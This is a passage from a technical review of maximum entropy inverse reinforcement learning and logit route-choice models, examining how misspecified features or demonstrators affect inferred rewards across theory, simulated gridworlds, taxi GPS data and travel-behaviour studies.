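The theorems don't contradict each other, because they measure error differently. If the true weight is $+0.02$ and the inferred one is $-0.02$, Hong and colleagues' squared distance is 0.0016, while Skalse and Abate's distance is 1. An agent that maximises the inferred reward always takes the worse action, but loses only 0.02 by doing so. How serious the error is depends on whether one cares about the ranking of the actions or the amount of reward lost.

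Several rewards fit the behaviour in the discount example, but Hong and colleagues assume a unique best one. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems, and call strong log-concavity "rather opaque". Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, and warn that anyone relying on their bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

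Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues about how much the worst case matters. Skalse and Abate think that reliably inferring preferences in real situations may be prohibitively difficult, while Hong and colleagues expect better models to lead to better rewards. But Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 paper cites Chan and colleagues' finding that reducing misspecification reduces the error in the reward, which supports the optimistic view of typical cases.

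The optimistic view seems closer to the truth when the features are few, non-redundant, and include everything the demonstrator cares about. The pessimistic theorems matter more for flexible rewards, such as neural networks or a separate weight for every state and action, because these can contain large rewards that cancel. But the forced pick is a problem for both views, because the true reward then lies outside the span of the features, so no true weights exist.

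### A perfect fit can still be wrong

Adding features can fix a poor fit. With unrestricted rewards this always works, because the reward $\ln \pi$ reproduces any policy $\pi$ without zero probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that when the model misspecifies the demonstrator, the reward it implies is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

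The rewards that fit perfectly are $\ln \pi$ and every reward that differs from it by potential shaping. Economists often choose among them by assuming a known reward for one action, such as doing nothing. The choice doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the original environment, because every reward in the set gives the same differences in value, but it can affect them greatly when the transitions change.

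In the small road network, a soft-optimal driver with a weight of $-0.693$ per turn makes the turn at the first junction 43% of the time. If the city swaps the two exits there, so that turning leads directly to the office and going straight leads to the second junction, the driver turns only 25% of the time. The model with reward $\ln \pi$ still predicts 43%, because both destinations have a soft value of zero under that reward. A reward with the number of turns as its only feature gives the correct prediction of 25%.

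### One reward for several environments

Demonstrations from several environments can resolve some of the ambiguity about rewards. Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing those environments, and an appendix to their paper extends the method's guarantees to misspecified experts. They assume that one weight vector $\tilde\theta$, close to the true weights $\theta_0$, makes the expert soft-optimal in every available environment. In Skalse and Abate's theory, the causal entropy model is robust to this kind of demonstrator, but Villin and colleagues add the condition that the expert pursues the same slightly wrong goal everywhere.

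Let $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ be the most that the expert loses in any environment, in true reward plus entropy, by pursuing $\tilde\theta$ instead of $\theta_0$. With high probability, and once there is enough data, the learned reward's loss in each environment is at most a constant times

$$\text{(sampling error)} + \varepsilon_{\text{mis}}.$$

The proof applies the ordinary guarantee to $\tilde\theta$, for which the demonstrations are exactly right, and then adds a term for the change from $\tilde\theta$ to $\theta_0$. More demonstrations reduce only the sampling error. A wrong noise level is a special case with a small effect. If the expert's inverse noise level is 10% below the assumed one, $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is proportional to $0.1^2$.

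In the formal statement, "close" means that $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta_0$ are within about 0.000005 of each other, for 100 steps, the noise level from the paper's experiments, and weight vectors of length up to 1. This threshold is probably much stricter than necessary. The assumption of a single reward is a more serious restriction because it excludes demonstrators like the one in the two-choice example, where no linear reward in the two picks explains both the free and the forced version. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two versions gives a weight of $-0.42$ on the second pick, which predicts that this pick is 1 with probability 40% in both. The correct probabilities are 65% and 14%.

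Even with a correct model, behavior in a new environment may depend on aspects of the reward that demonstrations in the old ones did not determine. This adds a second bias, which more data from the old environments cannot remove. In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from exactly soft-optimal experts and recorded its largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments. Learning a reward in a single environment did worse than copying a policy directly from one, with a loss of 0.18 compared with 0.15. When their method chose among ten environments, the loss fell to 0.03. Every state-action pair had its own weight in these experiments, so a single environment left many combinations of weights undetermined.

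### Prediction or preference

The case for using the weights only for prediction is that they are guaranteed to give the lowest log loss of any model in the family, no matter how the demonstrator chooses its actions. Reading the weights as preferences requires complete features and a demonstrator that is nearly soft-optimal for its true reward, and the fit in one environment can't confirm either condition.

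A maximum entropy fit can also get a preference backwards when it pools data from demonstrators who share one reward but differ in skill. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), one demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions and many others always take the worse. A fit with noise levels fixed in advance then ranks the worse action higher. For instance, if one demonstrator picks the better action 90% of the time, nine others never do, and all have the same assumed noise level, the weight on the better action is $\ln(0.09/0.91) = -2.31$. This weight predicts the group's behaviour correctly but reverses the shared preference. Kim and colleagues propose keeping every reward consistent with a stated limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator is, which requires the researcher to know such limits.

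One reason to treat the weights as approximate preferences is that predicting behaviour in a new environment requires something that carries over from the old one. A copied policy does not adjust when the roads lead somewhere else, as the example of the swapped exits shows. Assuming the wrong noise level does not distort the ranking of policies, and if the true reward is in the span of the features and the demonstrator is close to soft-optimal for it, the best-fit weights are close to the true ones. Skalse and Abate advise examining learned rewards carefully and combining them with other sources of data, and they do not recommend abandoning the method.

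Using the weights only to predict behaviour in the training environment seems the safer default, and a researcher who wants to use them for more than that can test whether they are stable. If the model is correct, weights fitted separately in two environments should agree up to sampling error, at least for the combinations of weights that can be identified in both. In the two-choice example, 100 free and 100 forced demonstrations would give estimates of about $0.62 \pm 0.21$ and $-1.79 \pm 0.29$ (± standard error) for the second weight. The difference is almost seven times its standard error, so even a small experiment would expose the missing feature. But a demonstrator who pursues the same mistaken goal in both environments would pass the test, and the weights would then predict its behaviour well without describing what it wants.

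## Controlled experiments with known rewards

Researchers who simulate the demonstrator choose its reward, so they can compare a fit with the truth. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between the inferred and true weights. Most experimenters instead measure return, the total true reward earned by a policy derived from the fitted reward. Others test how well the fitted model predicts the demonstrator's actions. The projection can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, because it has the lowest log loss in its family whether or not its weights resemble the true ones.

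### Rewards that combine two features

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) compared linear MaxEnt IRL with a nonlinear method on a gridworld called Objectworld. Its 32 by 32 cells contain randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The agent steps in one of four directions or stays put, but 30% of its actions move it in a random direction instead. A cell has a positive reward if it is within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within two cells of one with outer colour 2, a negative reward if it meets only the first condition, and zero reward otherwise.

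Let $a$ equal 1 when colour 1 is near and 0 otherwise, and define $b$ in the same way for colour 2. With rewards of $+1$ and $-1$, the true reward is

$$r = 2ab - a.$$

The features describe each colour separately, so a linear reward can include $a$ and $b$ but not their product. The linear reward in the two-choice example also lacked the product term.

In a one-step version, the agent picks one of four kinds of cell. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal for the true reward, the fitted weights are 0.43 for colour 1 and 1 for colour 2.

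| | Neither near | Only colour 1 | Only colour 2 | Both near | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | $-1$ | 0 | $+1$ | |
| Demonstrator | 19.7% | 7.2% | 19.7% | 53.4% | 0.46 |
| Projection | 10.6% | 16.3% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 0.28 |
| Agent that maximises the fitted reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The residual divergence is only 0.09 nats, yet the projection earns about 40% less than the demonstrator. The maximising agent gets the best possible reward, since both weights are positive and the best cells are near both colours. But on a map without colour 2, the same agent would choose cells near colour 1, which are worth $-1$ each, over cells worth 0.

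Levine and colleagues scored each learned reward by its *expected value difference*, which is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy that maximises the learned reward. The simulated demonstrators were soft-optimal, so the features were the only source of misspecification. Each method received between 4 and 128 eight-step demonstrations. The researchers repeated every test on eight random maps, and also scored each learned reward on four new maps with the objects in different places.

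The nonlinear method used a Gaussian process, a flexible model that gives similar rewards to states with similar features. With 16 or more demonstrations, its rewards performed as well as the true one. Linear MaxEnt IRL improved with more data and with a prior equivalent to an L1 penalty, but it still performed worse than the Gaussian process. It did even worse when the features were raw distances instead of yes-or-no thresholds, because a reward that is linear in distance can't represent a condition like "within three cells".

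They also simulated a three-lane highway where the reward favours speed but penalises driving at more than twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. With threshold features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than earlier methods on the highway used for the demonstrations, but much better on new highways. This may be because, as in the one-step example, a wrong linear reward can pick the right action as long as the same features keep occurring together. The Gaussian process also recovered the rule more accurately than the earlier methods when people drove the simulated car and tried to follow it.

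Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard to capture with a linear reward. They expected MaxEnt IRL to perform about as well as their method when given the right features, which agrees with the theory.

### Counting blue cells

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the linear reward with a neural network. The gradient of the likelihood with respect to each state's reward is still the demonstrator's visits to that state minus the model's. Backpropagation carries this difference to the network's parameters. With a single linear layer, the method reduces to ordinary MaxEnt IRL.

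Their demonstrators followed the optimal policy but took 30% of their actions at random, so the choice model was slightly wrong for every method, including the nonlinear ones. In Objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process but caught up as the number of demonstrations grew. Both did much better than linear MaxEnt IRL.

Wulfmeier and colleagues then designed a harder world, Binaryworld, in which every cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's nine features record which cells in the three-by-three block centered on it are blue. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

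A linear reward fits this task poorly. Suppose the agent can choose any of the 512 possible colour patterns, and the demonstrator chooses uniformly among the 126 with exactly four blue cells. Each feature then averages 4/9. The projection makes each cell blue independently with probability 4/9, so 26% of its patterns have four blue cells and 21% have five. With a reward of $+1$ for four blue cells, $-1$ for five and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 0.05, compared with 1 for the demonstrator. The residual is 1.35 nats. The nine fitted weights all equal $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$, so an agent that maximised the fitted reward would choose a pattern with no blue cells, for which the true reward is 0.

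In the full gridworld, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the neural network learned the rule and outperformed both the linear model and the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process predicted inaccurate rewards for patterns it had not seen. It assumes that similar patterns have similar rewards, but changing one cell from red to blue can turn the best pattern into the worst. So a nonlinear reward model works well only if it suits how the true reward varies.

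Like the 2011 study, they scored the return of maximising agents, but they also published maps of the learned rewards next to the true ones. The maps show whether a method found the right structure, but neither study reported a distance between the learned and true rewards.

### A comparison from 2026

The linear model is still a common baseline. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, label it "Classic" and compare it with rewards of the form

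$$r = -\tfrac12\, d(\phi, \theta)^2,$$

where $\theta$ is now a learned point in feature space and $d$ is the distance from it. In ordinary flat space, the formula expands to $\theta\cdot\phi - \tfrac12\|\phi\|^2 - \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$. This is a linear reward plus a fixed penalty and a constant, so it still adds up separate contributions from the features. In hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with radius, the distance depends on the features jointly. The reward can then express some combinations of features without any extra parameters.

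The researchers tested these rewards in Objectworld with up to 50 objects, repeating the 50-object test 16 times. The two hyperbolic rewards outperformed the linear, flat-distance and neural-network rewards, both on the original maps and on new ones. The score was again the true return, but they computed it for the soft-optimal policy of each learned reward as well as for the maximising agent. The linear reward did worse than the hyperbolic ones under both policies. The soft-optimal score is more informative about the projection than the earlier tests, because the estimator fits the soft-optimal policy.

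A neural network can represent far more rewards than the hyperbolic formula, so it probably did worse because of limited data or difficulties in training. The hyperbolic fits aren't exact maximum-likelihood estimates either. Rusu and colleagues dropped a distance-dependent factor from the gradient for numerical stability, and the modified loop generally stops at different parameters. The results are good evidence that this shape of reward suits Objectworld, but they don't show how the exact projection onto the hyperbolic family would perform.

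They also fitted recorded walks through a museum gallery, where the true reward is unknown. Simulated walks from one of the hyperbolic models stayed closest to the real ones, though the test set had only four walks. In the hyperbolic models, the interaction between two exhibits' features correlated with how often the same visitors approached both (about 0.5). The reported correlation for the linear model is $-0.07$, which can only reflect rounding error because a linear reward has no interactions by construction.

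### A noisy helicopter pilot

The main problem in these gridworlds was the features. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues instead tested a flawed demonstrator, using a simulated helicopter hovering task with random disturbances. They added noise to the optimal controller's actions and recorded five flights of 100 steps. They then fitted a quadratic cost with MCE IRL, flew the helicopter with the optimal controller for that cost, and measured the true cost of the flights.

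This controller did better than the demonstrations. A controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly, because that method looks for a cost that makes the demonstrations optimal, and no cost does so for such noisy flights.

The simulated helicopter's motion was linear and its true cost quadratic, the case noted earlier in which removing the noise can only help. A model with one position coordinate $x$ shows by how much. Let $x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + w_t$, where $a_t$ is the pilot's correction and $w_t$ is a gust with variance 1. Suppose that $x^2$ averages 2.67 over a long flight and $a^2$ averages 1.67. The fitted reward is then $-0.125\,x^2 - 0.25\,a^2$ per step, and its soft-optimal policy is

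$$a_t = -\tfrac12 x_t + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is random noise with variance 1. The optimal controller for the same reward makes the same correction, $-\tfrac12 x_t$, without the noise.

If the noise has variance $v$, the long-run average $X$ of $x^2$ satisfies $X = \tfrac14 X + v + 1$, so

$$X = \tfrac43(1+v),$$

and the average of $a^2$ is $\tfrac14 X + v$. Lowering $v$ from 1 to 0 reduces the average of $x^2$ from 2.67 to 1.33 and that of $a^2$ from 1.67 to 0.33. The expected cost therefore falls for any true cost that puts positive weights on $x^2$ and $a^2$, even if those weights are very different from the fitted ones.

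Given this argument, only sampling error could have made the MCE IRL controller worse than the demonstrator, and the experiment shows that five short flights provided enough data to prevent this. Ziebart and colleagues reported only the cost of the resulting flights, so the experiment does not show that the method recovered the true cost.

The improvement depends on a true cost that penalises spread. If the pilot had wanted to stay away from $x = 0$, with a true reward of $x^2$, removing the noise would have halved the return. Removing noise can also hurt when the true cost has a threshold. If the true cost is a fine for exceeding 58 km/h, the driver whose speeds average 60 km/h with a standard deviation of 5 pays it about 66% of the time, while an agent that always drives at 60 pays it every time.

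### Predicting pursuers and a mechanic

The same 2010 paper includes two tests of action prediction. In the first, three agents move around a four-by-four grid, and each receives a positive or negative reward for sharing a cell with each of the others. An agent's attempts to move succeed with a fixed probability between 20% and 100%. No agent is captured, so the chase continues for 40 steps.

The simulated agents have linear rewards but are not soft-optimal. For each action, an agent draws a planning horizon at random and acts optimally for that horizon. The resulting behaviour can be surprisingly rich. For example, an evader may help its pursuer corner another evader that the pursuer prefers, so that the pursuer leaves the first one alone.

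Ziebart and colleagues fitted MCE IRL and the 2008 likelihood to five trajectories in each of six settings, then compared their average log loss per action on a sixth trajectory. MCE IRL consistently predicted better across the three agents and six settings.

The difference is easy to understand for an agent with a low chance of moving successfully. Suppose it can try to move towards an enemy, with a 20% chance of success, or away from it. Reaching the enemy is worth $-v$, and every other outcome is worth 0. In MCE IRL, the odds of moving towards the enemy are $e^{-0.2v}$, which approach zero as $v$ grows. Under the 2008 likelihood, they are

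$$0.2\,e^{-v} + 0.8,$$

so the probability of moving towards the enemy never drops below 44%. No weight in the 2008 model can describe an agent that reliably avoids this risk.

This is good evidence for using causal entropy when transitions are random, although it doesn't test the projection theorem exactly. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose policies the researchers had to estimate. They fitted the agents in rotation, which may not reach the best joint fit. They also knew the true likes and dislikes but didn't report how close the fitted weights came to them.

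The other test simulates a mechanic who repairs a car that won't start. At each step, the mechanic tests or repairs one component. The features are the cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The mechanic computes the optimal value of each action, adds normally distributed noise to each, and takes the action with the highest total. The reward is in the span of the features, but the demonstrator is not quite soft-optimal because this choice rule is only close to Boltzmann-rational.

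MCE IRL predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on how often each action had occurred before, even when trained on about a tenth as much data. Its error rate soon reached the lowest level that the mechanic's randomness allowed. As with the Boltzmann-rational driver in the small road network, the fitted weights could have been wrong without making the predictions worse.

### Demonstrators with two routes

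Ke and colleagues studied demonstrators with several modes, and measured the learner's behaviour without inferring a reward. Besides the three-action problem described earlier, they used a three-by-three grid with an undesirable cell in the centre. The demonstrator sometimes passes this cell on one side and sometimes on the other. Each policy available to the learner assigns one direction to each cell, with some noise, so a policy can take both routes only through that noise.

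They listed every such policy and computed its exact divergence from the demonstrator's average state-action frequencies. The policy with the lowest $D(q\,\|\,p)$, the direction MaxEnt IRL uses, goes up between the two routes. The policy with the lowest $D(p\,\|\,q)$ goes around on the right.

They also tested the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a popular method that trains a policy to behave in ways a classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrator's behavior, is based on this divergence. In the grid, minimizing it also produced a policy that goes between the routes. In the three-action problem, the mixture policy has a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence than "always $a$" exactly when it picks the wrong action, $c$, less than half of the time.

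Because these tests use exact calculation, poor optimisation can't explain their results. But the results apply only to policies that always take the same direction in a given cell. A soft-optimal policy can randomise at the start and then avoid the centre, if the features identify the centre cell.

Ke and colleagues also ran larger tests on six simulated robots, comparing an approximate version of $D(p\,\|\,q)$ with the Jensen–Shannon method. The two performed similarly on three robots, and the $D(p\,\|\,q)$ version earned more on the other three. The demonstrators had only one mode, so these results give little evidence about how the methods handle several. Both algorithms also kept getting stuck until the researchers mixed some of the true reward, with a weight of 0.2, into the training signal. An ordinary user of imitation learning wouldn't have access to the true reward.

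### An expert that the learner cannot copy

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested learners that cannot behave like the demonstrator. In one experiment, a four-legged robot learns from a demonstrator that crosses a maze, but a barrier blocks the demonstrator's route in the learner's copy of the maze. The learner must take another route, which earns at most 0.9, compared with 1.0 for the demonstrator. In another experiment, the learner's episode ends after 50 steps, before it can reach the second half of the route.

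They compared two ways of copying actions directly with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning. The three versions used the same demonstrations and the same kind of learned reward, a neural network, and differed mainly in where the learner practised from:

- the normal starting point;
- states that the expert had visited;
- states visited by a policy that the learner could actually carry out.

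Of the versions that interact with the environment, only the last reached the goal in the blocked maze. With the 50-step limit, it learned faster than the version that practised from the expert's states, which makes sense because practising in states the learner cannot reach wastes effort.

Further tests changed the bodies of a simulated humanoid and the four-legged robot. The humanoid learner's right thigh, for example, was 50% thicker than the expert's, and its hips had a different range of motion. Learning was again faster when practice started from the states of a feasible policy than from the normal start. Copying actions consistently worked badly.

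All these tests measured true return. In the main experiments, the feasible states came from an optimal policy that the researchers had trained in the learner's own environment with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain may be smaller for someone who has only mediocre data from the learner.

Unlike a missing reward feature, a barrier or a different body violates the projection theorem's requirement that the demonstrator and learner act in the same environment, and the learner may be unable to match the demonstrator's feature averages. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues avoided a similar difficulty in the blocked maze by letting the learned reward depend only on the robot's horizontal position, because the two routes had to differ vertically. A reward based on both coordinates would have penalised the learner for taking the only open route.

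Starting practice from good states also helps because large environments are hard to search. In a small gridworld, soft value iteration finds the soft-optimal policy for any weights without exploring, so there would be no need to choose starting states for practice.

### What simulated demonstrators leave out

The experimenter decides how wrong the linear model is. It is almost useless in Binaryworld and nearly adequate in the car-repair test. Neither test measures how often the preferences of real drivers or animals depend on combinations like "near colour 1 but not colour 2". A ranking of methods in Objectworld therefore applies to one kind of missing feature, and the transfer tests use new maps from the same generator as the old ones.

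Simulated flaws are also more regular than real ones. Fixed random procedures generated the noise in the helicopter's controls and the pursuers' planning horizons, whereas real people get tired, learn as they go, and repeat mistakes. In most of these tests, the learner also had the exact transition probabilities, which a researcher studying an animal has to estimate. The highway test with human drivers is the most realistic of the experiments with a known goal, but its participants were trying to follow a rule someone else had chosen. People acting for their own reasons may not have a stable reward to recover.

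The experimenters knew their demonstrators' action probabilities in these simulations, so they could have calculated the residual divergence directly instead of bounding it from held-out data. Reporting it next to the return would show how closely poor prediction and lost reward go together. The relationship is unlikely to be simple, since the helicopter controller received more reward than its demonstrator, while in one-step Objectworld a residual of 0.09 nats accompanied a 40% loss of reward.

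## Evidence from drivers, travellers and animals

Nobody knows the true reward of a taxi driver or a mouse, so researchers who study real behaviour mostly judge a fitted model by how well it predicts. When a richer model predicts held-out behaviour better, the reduction in log loss estimates a lower bound on the residual divergence.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

For their 2008 study, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the records to roads and split them at long stops into about 13,000 trips. They dropped roughly 30% of the trips for being too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403. The dropped trips are probably the ones the model would have predicted worst, so the results describe fairly purposeful driving. The model used a single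 set of weights on the 22 features for every driver, destination and time of day.

Each model predicted a route from a trip's origin and destination:

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | $-7.91$ |
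| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | $-6.85$ |

MaxEnt IRL matched only about one percentage point more of the distance than the best rival, a statistically significant difference. The two matching scores consider only the most likely route, which in MaxEnt IRL is the one with the highest fitted reward, so they test an agent that maximises that reward. Only the log probability tests the projection. On that score MaxEnt IRL leads by 1.06 nats per trip (if the logarithms are natural), so it gave a typical trip almost three times the probability. The scored trips are described as training trips in the paper's text and as withheld trips in its table, but the difference should hardly matter with 22 weights and about 1,850 training trips.

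Some of the 1.06 nats may come from a shortcut. To save time and limit cycles, Ziebart and colleagues fitted MaxEnt IRL within a fixed class $C$ of "reasonably good paths" instead of all routes:

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau' \in C}\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau'))}.$$

The sum in the denominator has fewer terms than $Z(\theta)$, so every route in $C$ becomes more likely. At given weights, the log probability rises by $-\ln P_\theta(C)$, where $P_\theta(C)$ is the total probability of $C$ under the unrestricted model. If that were 35%, the restriction alone would add 1.05 nats. Ziebart and colleagues describe the restriction only for their own model, so the two log probabilities may not be comparable. The matching scores are safer evidence, because the best route overall is very likely to be in $C$.

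The restriction also changes the model family. The new family is still exponential, so the Pythagorean identity holds for drivers who stay within $C$, but a trip outside $C$ has probability zero and infinite log loss. If $C$ left out the two-turn road in the small network, no weight could give a finite loss for the driver who takes that road at weekends. The restricted model may not be soft-optimal for any linear reward on the original road network, because whether a route is reasonably good can depend on the whole route.

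To interpret the weights, Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds, using interstate driving at 65 miles per hour as the standard. They also fitted a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which helps to discourage routes made of many short roads. Drivers surely don't care where a digital map divides road segments, so the penalty must stand for something else, perhaps the junctions.

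### Adding context

*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, adds time of day, accidents, construction and congestion to the model. The extended model matched 82.6% of route distance, and matched at least 90% of the route on 61.0% of trips. The fastest-route model scored almost the same as before (72.5% and 44.0%), so the test trips were probably about as hard. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the added context, which suggests that the 22 original features left out things that drivers respond to.

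The follow-up also applied the method to a day's activities of 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. Describing a person's day took 118.3 bits on average with the fitted model and 122.6 with a simple Markov chain, a gain of 4.3 bits, or about 3 nats. The fitted model used age, gender and time of day, which the chain did not, so the gain may come more from this information than from modelling a reward.

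Ziebart and colleagues point out that if the state doesn't record how long an activity has lasted, the model's durations follow a geometric distribution, in which the shortest is always the most likely. But people brush their teeth for about 90 seconds. This is a real case of the demonstrator who always continues three times and then stops, and a better reward for each activity would not fix the mismatch.

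### Recursive logit

Travel economists reached the same model from a different starting point. In *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) introduced what is now called *recursive logit*. A traveller chooses one road link at a time, picking the link with the highest sum of three terms: a utility that depends on measured attributes such as travel time, a random term that the traveller knows and the researcher doesn't, and the expected value of the rest of the trip.

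If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, then the expected value of the best option is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This gives the soft value equations. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, prove that with linear rewards MCE IRL is equivalent to the *nested fixed point* method, which economists use to estimate such models. Recursive logit estimates therefore converge to the projection too, provided that the sum over routes is finite. (It could be infinite because the model allows a traveller to drive in circles.)

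The model has a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. For two routes with the same origin and destination,

$$\frac{p_\theta(\tau_1)}{p_\theta(\tau_2)} = \exp\big(\theta\cdot(\phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2))\big),$$

so their relative probability doesn't depend on what other routes exist. If the city closes a road, every remaining route gains the same percentage of traffic. Real drivers would probably switch mostly to routes that resemble the closed one.

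In the small road network, a turn weight of zero gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, although two of them share their first stretch. *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau, 2015) uses a network with this layout to show what is wrong with the basic model. If the two overlapping routes are nearly identical, one would expect half the drivers to take the separate route. Ziebart and colleagues used the same layout in 2008 to argue the opposite, that routes with equal rewards should be equally likely, and they criticised the Boltzmann-rational model for giving the separate route a probability of one half.

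The right answer depends on why drivers differ from the model. If their unmeasured reasons apply to each complete route separately, the answer is one third. If the reasons apply to stretches of road, such as a pleasant view on the shared part, they affect the appeal of both overlapping routes, and the answer is closer to one half.

### Routes that share unmeasured qualities

The *nested recursive logit* of Mai and colleagues allows for this by giving each link $k$ its own noise level $\mu_k$:

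$$V(k) = \mu_k \ln \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{v(a \mid k) + V(a)}{\mu_k}\right),$$

where $v(a \mid k)$ is the measured utility of going from link $k$ to link $a$. Suppose all roads in the small network have equal rewards and the noise level is 1 at the first junction and $\mu$ at the second. The second junction is then worth $\mu \ln 2$, so the direct road has probability $1/(1 + 2^\mu)$. This is 33% when $\mu = 1$, 41% when $\mu = 0.5$, and close to 50% when $\mu$ is close to zero.

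Closing a road now increases traffic by a larger percentage on similar routes than on dissimilar ones. In another example, six routes form two groups of three, and one route carries 54% of the traffic. When that route closes, traffic rises by 151% on each of the other two routes in its group and by 93% on each route in the other group.

Mai and colleagues fitted both models to 1,832 car trips recorded by GPS in Borlänge, Sweden, on a network of 7,459 links. The measured attributes were travel time, left turns, U-turns and the number of links. They also tried adding *link size*, a measure of the traffic expected on a link, to the basic model to correct for overlap between routes. They computed the held-out losses over 40 random splits, training on 80% of the trips and testing on the rest each time.

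| Model | Log-likelihood, all trips | Held-out loss (nats per trip) |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | $-6303.9$ | 3.392 |
| Nested recursive logit | $-6187.9$ | 3.336 |
| Recursive logit with link size | $-6045.6$ | 3.252 |
| Nested recursive logit with link size | $-5952.0$ | 3.204 |

The best model gains 0.188 nats per trip over basic recursive logit, so the projection onto the basic family has a residual divergence of at least about that much. Sampling error can't explain the gain, because with four weights and about 1,470 training trips it should lower the basic model's log-likelihood by only about 0.001 nats per trip, or a few times that under misspecification. The typical probability assigned to the route a driver actually took rises from 3.4% under the basic model to 4.1% under the best one.

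Adding link size produced 0.140 of the 0.188 nats gained, and then varying the noise level produced the other 0.048. All four models base each choice only on the current link and the trip's endpoints, so they cannot represent a driver's preference for the route they took yesterday. The true residual could therefore be much larger than 0.188 nats.

The better models also give different estimates of drivers' preferences. In basic recursive logit, drivers avoid an extra link as strongly as 0.165 units of extra travel time. This falls to 0.115 units when link size is included, and to 0.105 in the best model. The equivalent for a left turn changes much less, from 0.37 to 0.35 units. So part of drivers' apparent dislike of links in the basic model was an effect of overlapping routes.

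### Testing the model without a rival

A comparison of predictions can reveal misspecification only if the researcher has thought of a better model. *A Misspecification Test for Logit Based Route Choice Models* (Mai, Frejinger and Bastin, 2014) instead applies White's information matrix test to the same trips. The test compares estimates of $\Sigma$ and $K$, the two matrices in the sandwich formula, which should be equal if the model is true.

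The test strongly rejected basic recursive logit, with a p-value of about $10^{-14}$. The same test on an equal number of trips simulated from a recursive logit model gave a p-value of 0.99, so the rejection doesn't seem to be an artefact of the sample size. The test assumes that trips are independent, which trips by the same driver may not be, but the p-value is so small that the rejection would probably hold even with some dependence.

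Adding link size improved the fit, but the test rejected that model just as strongly. As they point out, the test can't identify the cause. Routes might share unmeasured qualities, or the model might lack an important variable. The test also doesn't measure how much the misspecification affects prediction, so it complements the held-out comparison.

### Deadlines and batteries

Recursive logit gives every route some probability, including ones that would miss a deadline or drain an electric car's battery. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) excludes any route whose accumulated cost exceeds a limit. The next choice then depends on the path so far, because a driver who has used most of the battery has fewer options at the same junction. Adding the accumulated cost to the state restores the Markov property. The result is a logit model over the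 feasible routes, like the 2008 taxi model but with an explicit feasibility rule. In experiments on synthetic and real networks, it gave more realistic predictions when limits mattered, and estimation was more stable on networks with many cycles.

A hard limit can distort the fitted weights. Suppose someone hires a bicycle that they must return within 30 minutes, and can choose routes of 10, 20 or 40 minutes. They don't mind how long they ride, so they take each of the two permitted routes half of the time. With riding time as the only feature, MaxEnt IRL fits a weight of $-0.075$ per minute:

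| Route | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Projection | 63% | 30% | 7% |

The fitted model has the right average time, 15 minutes, but it implies a dislike of riding that doesn't exist. It also takes the forbidden route on one trip in fifteen.

### Animals whose goals change

A thirsty mouse looks for water, and after drinking it may prefer to go home. Suppose it repeatedly comes to a junction with water on the left and its nest on the right. It is thirsty half of the time, and it turns left 90% of the time when thirsty and 10% of the time otherwise. If the state doesn't include thirst, MaxEnt IRL gives water and the nest equal weights, as if the mouse didn't care which way it went.

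If thirst lasts for a while, earlier turns help to predict the next one. If the mouse switches between thirsty and not thirsty with probability 10% from one visit to the next, it repeats its previous turn about 76% of the time. A model that uses only the last turn therefore gains 0.14 nats per visit over the fixed-reward model. A model that could observe thirst directly would gain 0.37 nats.

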